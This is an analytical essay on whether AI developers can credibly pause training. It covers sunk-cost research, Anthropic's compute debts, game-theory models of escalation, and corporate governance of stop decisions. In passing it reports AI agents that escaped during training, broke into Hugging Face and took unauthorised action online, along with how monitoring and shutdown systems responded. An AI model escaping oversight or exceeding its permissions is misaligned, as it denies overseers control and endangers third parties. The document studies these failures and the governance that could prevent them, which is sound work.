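Later work mostly supports the basic effect, though the effect is often small. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated a simple test of it across 36 groups of participants (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014). Participants imagined holding a ticket to a football match on a freezing day, and those who imagined having paid for it were roughly 0.3 standard deviations more inclined to go than those who imagined getting it free. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues pooled decades of experiments (*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, 2012) and found that people were more inclined to persist with a failing course of action when they had spent more on it and when they were responsible for the original decision.

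The effect is less reliable outside the laboratory. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, even after accounting for the players' performance. Camerer and Weber reanalysed the data in 1999 and found a weaker effect, and a 2015 study of later seasons by Leeds, Leeds and Motomura found none. In Zambia, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold water purifier door to door, gave some buyers a surprise discount after they had agreed to a price, and found that households that paid more did not use it more.

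Past spending can also give a rational person reason to persist. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) gives three reasons. Spending can reveal how close a project is to success, a reputation for finishing things can be valuable, and a person who has used up most of their money may be unable to afford an alternative.

The first reason can favor either continuing or stopping. Suppose a project needs $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion or $4 billion, each equally likely. At the outset the expected cost is $2.5 billion. If $2 billion has not been enough, the expected remaining cost is $1.5 billion, so continuing looks better than starting did. But if there was also a one in five chance at the outset that the project would never work, that chance rises to one in three after $2 billion without success, and to one in two after $3 billion.

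None of the three reasons applies strongly to a big pretraining run that has failed a safety test. The developer already knows fairly well how much computing the run needs, so it learns little from what it has spent so far. A reputation for always finishing would hurt a company that wants people to believe it can stop. The largest developers can usually pay for other projects. Past spending is more informative when a developer is trying to repair a misbehaving model, because nobody knows how long that will take.

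### What helps organisations withdraw

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. Telling people that others would judge how they made the decision, rather than how it turned out, also reduced their spending.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, gave managers a simulated product launch that was going badly, and many ignored or reinterpreted the bad news. Setting a stopping rule beforehand or bringing in a new decision-maker reduced the problem. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found a similar pattern, with banks writing off more bad loans after their senior managers left. The new managers may have seen the loans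 more clearly, but they also had a reason to write them off early, while they could still blame their predecessors.

Limits can also make people quit too soon. Chip Heath (1995) found in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* that people who had set a budget often stopped when they reached it, even if spending a little more would have paid off. For a training run, a limit based on test results would therefore be better than one based on money. The limit also has to be hard to change. Anthropic's old policy had a limit based on test results, but the company withdrew it when it looked likely to apply.

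No direct evidence shows that sunk-cost bias has kept any AI company from stopping. The argument is an analogy from students, sports teams and banks. Testing it would require comparing training runs with similar prospects but different past spending, or checking whether executives who inherited a run stopped it more readily than those who launched it. No AI company has published the records needed for either test. The few known cases don't suggest a strong bias, since OpenAI abandoned training of the model that escaped in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after building it. Even if a company did continue a doubtful run, the payments it still owed might explain the decision without any bias.

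### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest by 2045. Other published totals are lower because they are based on earlier documents or count fewer kinds of contract. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts cloud computing alone at at least $475 billion.

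Anthropic can't avoid most of these payments by using less computing power. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, in which about 80% of $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. These obligations are like the $300 million of chip rent in the example, so their effect on a decision to pause depends on whether Anthropic could use the chips for something else during the pause.

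A short pause in pretraining could well raise Anthropic's revenue for a few months by freeing chips to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, while at least two thirds went to training, research and internal use. It also quotes Anthropic as saying that "customer demand exceeds available compute". Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in computing and brought in $16.3 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar spent, though extra capacity would probably earn less than that.

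Leaving the chips idle would be very expensive. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's rent to SpaceXAI for Nvidia chips comes to about $3.1 billion a month once all of them are delivered, which Anthropic expected in December. Six weeks of that contract costs about $4.3 billion. AI Futures Project's proposed pause would idle the chips used for research, so it would cost Anthropic much more than moving chips from training to customers.

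Holding back a finished model brings in no such revenue, so in the short run the contracts are a stronger reason against this kind of pause, which slows capabilities least.

Over several years, though, Anthropic needs new models to bring in much more revenue. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, about $381 billion falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* cites an analyst who put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion in late October. Revenue would have to grow by about 45% to cover those payments alone. In a passage that Kahn quotes, Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

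Customers have made no comparable promise to Anthropic. In June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If a long pause let a rival's models become better than its own, Anthropic could lose customers within weeks and still owe its suppliers for years.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing has added to that. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year while payments averaged $117 billion, the June reserve alone would cover the gap for about three and a half years. If revenue fell by half, it would last less than two. Other costs would shorten both periods, but neither calculation suggests that Anthropic can't afford to stop pretraining for six weeks, though a halt of several years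 could ruin it.

Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. If the company has kept to that, it could also afford to give up some growth for safety. But the payments due in the year from September 2026 are nearly ten times the $7.3 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Signing such contracts makes an earlier promise to pause much more expensive to keep, which is a case of time inconsistency.

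A developer that expected to need a long pause could negotiate the right to postpone deliveries and payments during one. Suppliers would charge more for this, and paying the higher price would be evidence that the developer took its promise to pause seriously. The right to postpone would also make pausing cheaper, which money spent on a safety laboratory doesn't do. However, companies build capacity partly to discourage rivals, and a right to postpone would weaken that effect.

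### Lenders and the rest of the industry

Ordinary debt could restrict a developer further, because lenders can demand repayment or seize assets after a missed payment. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's bonds have a BB+ rating, one notch below investment grade. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) lists possible financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Before the prospectus became public, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet.

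Suppliers that get paid whether or not Anthropic trains have little reason to object to a short pause, but they would worry about one long enough to threaten their payments. Google sells computing to Anthropic and also competes with it, so during such a pause it could lose money Anthropic owes it but gain customers.

OpenAI's finances looked weaker, at least in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts showing revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI. A company that loses about $21 billion a year on its operations depends on continued funding from investors. If OpenAI was still in that position in 2026, it could stop training for two weeks without trouble, but a pause that made investors doubt its growth might endanger it even before any customers left.

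### What shareholders can demand

A listed company does not always have to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law protects directors who balance these interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders with at least 2% of a listed company's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over how directors balance these interests. A pause with a documented safety reason would very probably survive such a suit.

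Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote the pause down. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concludes that outside shareholders will have "zero voice" in running the company. They can still influence the decision by selling their shares, because a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep staff who own shares.

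The law allows directors to choose safety but doesn't require it. They could instead decide that staying in the lead serves the public, which has been Anthropic's own argument against pausing unilaterally.

### What Anthropic told investors about delays

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might sacrifice some profit. It disclosed the pretraining delay and said that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. It also said that its directors' wider duties might conflict with its financial performance and lower the value of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes another warning, that Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant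 expense". These disclosures would make Anthropic legally safer if it paused later.

But Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus why it would be reluctant to slow down. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic treats pacing as a matter for the whole industry and says its business will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Anthropic also admits that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

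Investors have heard that delays may happen and that the company's future depends on the process those delays are meant to slow. They would have commercial reasons to complain about a long pause, even if they had no legal ones.

### How the share price reacted

Amodei's essay of 30 November, which gave the dates of the pretraining delay and the new 14-day wait, was the first big test of how investors in a listed AI developer would respond to such news. MarketBeat reports that the developer's shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, but the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

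They already knew about most of it, because the prospectus had disclosed the delay more than three weeks before trading began on the Nasdaq, so even the first buyers there could take it into account.

Other news could easily explain the rise. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes after the market closed that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares had already gained about 11% on the Friday before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). An analyst had predicted that Anthropic's revenue pace could approach $89.1 billion by December. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, adds that several banks had recently recommended the stock and that bargain hunters had bought it after it fell below the $83 offer price.

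According to the same report, the essay reassured some investors about how carefully Anthropic develops its models, while MarketBeat lists the delay as bad news for the shares. Neither source offers evidence that could separate the essay's effect from other factors.

The shares also moved sharply without any news of a delay. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that they fell 9% on 24 November, while CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out AI computing, fell 8%. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, records a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a close of $121.04 on 3 December, a rise of 64% in eight days.

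A six-week delay would be very hard to detect among such movements. If it postponed all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and investors discounted them at 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.1% of its value. At the $1.3 trillion valuation that Scripps News gave, that is roughly $15 billion. The true figure could be smaller, because Anthropic still had products to sell, or larger if the company lost customers permanently because of the delay. Tech Trenches concluded that the market "did not read six weeks as a cost", but investors could have expected a $15 billion loss and still had enough other reasons to buy.

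## Whether models of brinkmanship and escalation fit companies

A developer's decision to stop depends on its rivals as well as its debts, and rivals can push each other further than either wants to go. The best-known models of this come from Cold War strategy, a party game and the economics of factories. These models have different implications for a promise to stop, so it matters which of them fit AI companies.

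### A threat that leaves something to chance

A nuclear power can't easily frighten another by threatening all-out war, because carrying out the threat would destroy it too. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described a way round this. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion won't believe him, but if he rocks the boat, the companion has reason to worry, because it could tip over without anyone choosing to drown.

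In what Schelling called brinkmanship, one side deliberately creates a risk of disaster that both sides can recognise and neither fully controls, and maintains it until the other gives way. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper, where either side may slip and drag the other down.

Suppose a crisis carries a 1% chance of disaster each week, and each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster and 50 by giving way. Holding out for another week adds an expected loss of about 10, so it is worth doing if the other side has more than roughly a 20% chance of giving way that week. The calculation is the same in the tenth week as in the first. By then the two sides have run a total risk of almost 10%, which neither would have accepted at the start.

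### Do AI companies use risk as a threat?

Brinkmanship requires a demand that the other side can meet to end the danger. Schelling pointed out that a threat of destruction may deter an enemy only if it comes with an implied promise to spare him if he complies. No AI company is known to have told a rival to drop out or face a growing risk of disaster. If a rival did drop out, the company would probably keep developing AI, so the rival would have given up its lead without becoming much safer. With several developers in the race, the danger from the others would also remain.

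The companies therefore seem to produce risk mostly as a by-product of competing. Schelling allowed for unintended risk too. When tension rises, both superpowers put their forces on alert to protect themselves, and the alerts make an accidental war more likely. An aggressor who foresees this may hold back even though nobody has threatened him. An AI company might also hold back a model because it expects its rivals to respond by rushing out theirs.

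His account of how governments lose control fits the companies much better. He wrote that leaders in a crisis act on incomplete evidence and false alarms, and that the outcome can depend on who is in the room. The September escape surprised OpenAI in much the same way, but OpenAI wasn't using the risk to get anything from Google or Anthropic.

Schelling also warned that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of disaster from each new model is either 10% or 1%, and considers the two equally likely. One release without a disaster should lower the probability it gives to the 10% figure only from 50% to about 48%.

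Sacks complained that the companies were blackmailing the public, which would be closer to brinkmanship because it includes a demand for the rules they want. But a threat to keep raising a shared risk is weak if the person making it can stop at any time, since the other side can wait for him to stop. And if the companies are right that stopping on their own wouldn't end the danger, they can't offer Congress safety in exchange for a law, though a law that bound everyone might still provide it.

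In a game of chicken, a company can gain by convincing its rival that it can't stop. Jack Clark's remark that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal sounds like an attempt to do this, except that he also said he might want a brake.

Another of Schelling's examples may fit the companies better. An armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either might shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling wanted to know whether each side's fear increases the other's until somebody shoots. He assigned each side a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gains 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5.

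Schelling then gave each side a 20% chance of attacking even when it would do better not to. Choosing to hold back was still worth 0.64 to each side if the other chose the same, while choosing to attack was worth 0.4. With these payoffs, both sides choose to attack only when the chance of an unreasonable attack reaches one half. So moderate doubts about each other need not push two companies that prefer a joint pause into a race. However, Schelling assumed that both sides knew the 20% figure, whereas companies have to guess the chance.

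### Bidding more than the prize is worth

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose the prize is 100 and bids rise in steps of 5. A has bid 95 and B has bid 100. If A stops, A loses 95. If A bids 105 and B then stops, A loses only 5, so A bids 105. B would now lose 100 by stopping, so B has the same reason to bid 110.

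Bidding can escalate this way even if neither bidder is influenced by sunk costs. Each raise adds 10 to what the bidder pays and might win 100, so it is worth making if there is more than a one in ten chance that the other bidder will stop. This is still true when the bid reaches 500. As in Schelling's crisis, each step can be reasonable even though the bidders end up paying far more than the prize is worth. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) quotes Shubik's report that total payments of three to five dollars for a single dollar were not uncommon. Shubik recommended playing the game at a party, when spirits were high and people were slow to calculate.

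Bidders who calculate from the start can avoid the trap. *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) found that if two bidders for a prize of 100 each have 250 to spend and know it, the first should open with 60 and the second should stay silent. Working backwards from the budget, a bidder who has already bid 155 can jump to 250 for another 95, which is worth paying to be certain of the prize, so nobody will challenge a bid of 155. A bidder at 60 can likewise jump to 155 for another 95. The second bidder would have to pay 155 to bid that amount first, which is more than the prize is worth.

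Having more bidders can also help. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, found equilibria in which three bidders take turns leapfrogging the leaders and all keep some of the gains. They also showed that if the bidders are rational, the auctioneer can't expect to collect more than the prize is worth, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. The auction alone doesn't prove that money spent on a race between AI companies must be wasted, though it may be.

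Training budgets resemble the bids because a company that falls behind doesn't get its money back. But the company in second place still has customers. If the losing bidder received 60, finishing first would be worth only 40 more than finishing second, and a raise of 10 would be worth making only if the other bidder had more than a one in four chance of stopping. A bidder who stopped at 50 would gain 10. Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars a year, though only one of them can have the best model at any time.

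The auction also ends when one bidder stops, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. A developer can skip one round of releases, keep selling its existing model and return for the next, so it loses much less by pausing than a bidder does by stopping. The auction better describes companies that expect one model to win permanently, because second place may then be worth almost nothing.

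### Building capacity as a promise to compete

A company can also try to make rivals give way by building before they do. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979) analysed how an established firm can use investment to influence what a newcomer expects. In an earlier theory, firms kept idle factories to scare newcomers away. Dixit objected that a newcomer would ignore those factories unless the firm would want to use them after the newcomer arrived.

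The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* explain that once a firm has built capacity, it pays only to run it, while a newcomer must pay for both building and running. Suppose a unit of computing capacity costs 30 to build and 20 to run, and the price is 140 minus the number of units sold. Suppose the newcomer must also pay 450 to enter.

If neither firm has built anything, each would sell 30 units. The newcomer would earn 900 before its entry cost of 450, so it would enter. If the established firm has already built 48 units, it will use all of them even against a competitor, because each costs only 20 to run. The newcomer could then earn at most 441, by selling 21 units, which wouldn't cover its entry cost, so it stays out. Building 60 units would work no better than building 50, because the firm would use only 50 of them once the newcomer arrived.

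A developer's investment in chips makes its promise to stop less believable. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and draws 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling. The purchase price works out to $6,000 a year, and electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $1,050. An owner who switches the chip off saves only the electricity, so rivals who know this will expect the owner to keep it running.

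However, a developer that owns chips has committed itself only to using them, so rivals can still believe a promise to move them from pretraining to serving customers. The developer could make this promise more convincing by leasing the chips to someone else for the length of the pause, with no right to take them back early. The lease would also have to prohibit the developer from having the tenant train models for it.

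*The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, identifies a limit to the model. If a firm can avoid some fixed costs by closing, it may prefer to leave the market after a newcomer arrives, which can make some methods of deterrence useless. This applies to a developer that rents chips by the month, but not to Anthropic, which must pay for most of its contracted computing whether or not it uses it.

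*Uncertainty and entry deterrence* (Maskin, 1999) shows that when demand or costs are uncertain, a firm must build more capacity to keep a newcomer out, which makes this strategy less attractive. Demand for AI several years from now is very uncertain. AI companies may therefore be building data centres mainly because they expect to need the computing power, but whatever their reason, the data centres make it harder for them to stop.

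### How companies differ from states

Unlike the superpowers in Schelling's book, AI companies have governments above them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the August slowdown to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement, but he thought that the White House's plan to vet frontier models, or the standards body that Hassabis had proposed, could have a similar effect. Drivers obey the flag because officials can penalise them, and a government can penalise companies in the same way, whereas nobody can penalise both the United States and China.

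States may still have selfish reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. In one version, the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and racing while an equally capable rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

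The decision then depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning. Under the paper's formulas, two equally capable states both race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. If the harm would be more than about 8.9 times that value, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to. A large lead can make the two states choose differently. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, and the harm would be twice the value of winning, the leader pauses and the other state races.

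Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes to argue that states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence shows growing concern, but setting up an institute is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, which suggests that the American government still puts a very high value on winning.

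In a catastrophe, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested, but they don't have to pay for harm beyond the company's assets and insurance. If a catastrophe is no worse for them than coming second and getting nothing, its cost in the model is zero, and both companies race.

Second place, on the other hand, is worth much more to a company than to a state that fears domination by its rival. If the loser gets 70% of what the winner gets, two equally capable companies can pause together even when the harm assigned to a catastrophe is zero. Pausing is worth 0.85 to each if the other pauses, while racing against a pausing rival is worth about 0.82. The margin is small, and each company must still believe the other's promise. But the result means companies could sometimes find it easier than states to stop, despite having less to lose from a catastrophe.

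States can also punish one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training, and go as far as bombing data centres. This threat could make a promise to stop more credible, since a state that secretly broke the promise might lose the project anyway.

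It would also bring back the kind of danger Schelling described. A government that disables a rival's data centre can't be sure how the rival will respond, and the exchange could grow into a war that neither wants. A company that sabotaged a competitor's training run would be committing a crime. The punishments it can lawfully use, such as speeding up its own work, cutting prices or hiring the competitor's staff, are milder and carry little risk of war.

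Companies can also end a race peacefully by merging, which states rarely do. OpenAI's charter promised something close to this when it offered to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. A merger ends the rivalry between two companies, but others can still race, and there are more developers near the frontier than states that could lead it. Most models of brinkmanship have only two sides, so each can see who must give way, whereas each of five companies can reasonably wait for another to do so.

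A board can replace a chief executive much more easily than most countries can replace their leader, which weakens a company's threats as well as its promises.

### Small steps that invite an answer

If rivals can escalate step by step, they may be able to de-escalate the same way. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the superpowers to do this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond with a concession of its own. It then makes the concession on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return. The concession should be easy for the other side to check, and small enough that the first side can still defend itself.

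If the other side responds, the first side takes a larger step. If it doesn't, the first side can try a few more small steps, but it should resist any attempt to exploit them. Osgood hoped the exchange would build trust, so that neither side would need it at the start. His scheme gives a company an option between stopping alone for years and waiting for everyone else, and it limits the company's losses if its rivals don't respond.

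President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Eight weeks later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But the three governments had already agreed to hold talks on a test ban, so his announcement may have helped without being the cause.

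Amodei's September pledge to admit embedded evaluators followed much of Osgood's advice, since it was public and unconditional, and Anthropic gave up fairly little by making it. Altman matched it the same day, though the access OpenAI later granted was narrower. The White House accord also required outside assessment, so OpenAI might have admitted evaluators without Anthropic's example. The exchange is decent evidence that a public step can prompt a rival to respond quickly, though it gives less reason to expect the rival to do as much.

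OpenAI didn't respond to Anthropic's pretraining delay by committing to delay anything itself. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News, but these were proposed as future rules.

Osgood's scheme suggests some reasons for the difference. A six-week delay is a large first step between close rivals, and outsiders couldn't check it. Anthropic also said it was delaying because of its own needs, so a rival satisfied with its own safety work had no obvious reason to copy it. Rivals may have had no pretraining run due to start in those weeks. One matched step and one unmatched step are too few to show which reason mattered most.

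OpenAI's August pause is harder to classify. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman as saying that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". This is close to what Osgood proposed, except that OpenAI announced its two-week halt only after it ended.

*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first declined to join OpenAI's pause, but temporarily halted some reinforcement learning two weeks after the announcement. Both developers interrupted training in 2026 after their agents misbehaved. In Anthropic's case, AI agents in testing environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet. Anthropic may therefore have been responding to the same problem, although the timing makes its halt look like a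 response to OpenAI's.

A company that wanted to test Osgood's scheme properly could announce a one-week delay to a particular pretraining run and let an embedded evaluator confirm both the original date and the new one. It could then offer to delay the run by a second week if a named rival delayed one of its own runs by a week. If the rival ignored the offer, the company would have lost about 8% of a three-month lead.

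## Who inside a company can order a stop

A company that offers to delay a training run needs someone with the authority to delay it and to keep it delayed when colleagues object. A rival deciding whether to rely on the offer would want to know who that person is, whether they would hear about a bad test result in time, and who could replace them.

The number of people who must agree also matters. Suppose four people would each support a stop half the time, independently of one another. The company would stop 94% of the time if any one of them could order it, but only 6% of the time if all four had to agree. Letting any one person order a stop would also cause more false alarms, so a company might sensibly allow it for a halt of a few hours but not six months.

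### From an alert to a halt

When OpenAI's model escaped in September, a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run continued for about two and a half hours.

According to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since described a system called Control Room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research job has no off switch of its own. But a faster switch would have saved little time in the September run unless the shutdown itself took most of those two and a half hours. Otherwise, the delay came mainly from people deciding what to do.

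OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face in the original attack. That would have left plenty of time to stop them if somebody had acted on the alert.

After a failed safety test, a team usually writes up the result, other people argue about what it means, and executives decide whether to postpone something expensive. If the executives decide to carry on, only people with power over them can stop them.

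### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but failed to keep him out. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no legal duty to increase profits. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff campaigned for his return, and he had his job back five days later, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board.

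OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they didn't control what the company needed to keep running. Microsoft supplied its computing power and had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees owned valuable shares, and the dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion. If most employees had gone to Microsoft, they could have built similar models there with no nonprofit above them. OpenAI would have lost most of its staff, but AI development wouldn't have slowed much.

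The directors also explained very little in public, so employees had to decide whether to back a chief executive they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. The board itself sometimes lacked the information it would have needed to stop a release. Toner said in 2024 that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The crisis did not directly test an order to stop. Fortune mentions reports that safety concerns contributed to the dismissal, but a law firm that reviewed the decision for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that neither safety nor the pace of development had caused it. An order to postpone one training run would also have alarmed staff and investors much less than the dismissal did. But if a chief executive refused to obey such an order, the board's last resort would again be to dismiss him, and directors have now seen how badly a dismissal can go.

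### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI settled these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so they would be much harder to drop than a policy it wrote for itself.

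The terms expressly mention halting releases, which gives directors who are worried about a model a milder option than dismissing Altman. The terms do not expressly mention halting training, so a committee that wanted to stop a pretraining run would have to argue that this was one of the safety measures it could require.

The pressures that defeated the old board remain. At the time of the restructuring, Altman and most of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, and Microsoft owned about 27% of the company. The foundation owned about 26%, so a long pause that hurt the business would also leave the foundation with less money for charity.

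Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and then chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so Altman can approve a change to a rule that is about to constrain him, unless the board intervenes.

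The safety reviews that OpenAI introduced in 2026 partly make up for this, because a model that hasn't passed one stays at its current stage without anyone ordering a halt. The review before staff use matters because employees who use a model can give it access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure.

These reviews don't interrupt a training run that is still in the research stage. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would fill that gap for reinforcement learning. But OpenAI was still working on the framework that would turn the proposal into rules.

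### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

At Anthropic, most decisions about whether to stop are made by the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3.0 of the policy, staff experts draft each Risk Report and other employees look for weaknesses in it. These two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Anthropic promises to tell its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly, but only after the decision is made.

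The officer is not very independent of the chief executive. Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in 2024, and both are among Anthropic's seven co-founders. Each co-founder owns shares worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The officer also interprets the policy, and so can sometimes decide that a rule doesn't apply.

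The board and the trust must both approve when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, so the trust can veto that decision. But the chief executive and the officer approve the reasoning in the report, and if they conclude that the models are safe enough regardless of what rivals do, they don't need the trust's approval.

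Otherwise the trust's power comes mainly from choosing directors. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and vote a single special share. Anthropic told investors that this share still lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board after the listing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a training run against Amodei's wishes would therefore need directors willing to replace him or order him to stop it.

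The trustees may not control enough board seats to order a stop. NPR counts four of the seven seats as the trust's, but HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the fourth comes with a condition. The trust chooses three directors by itself. Shareholders choose three more, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, is joining that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the other six directors split evenly over a stop, the seventh would decide, and that director would be someone the founders had accepted and the trustees couldn't remove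 alone.

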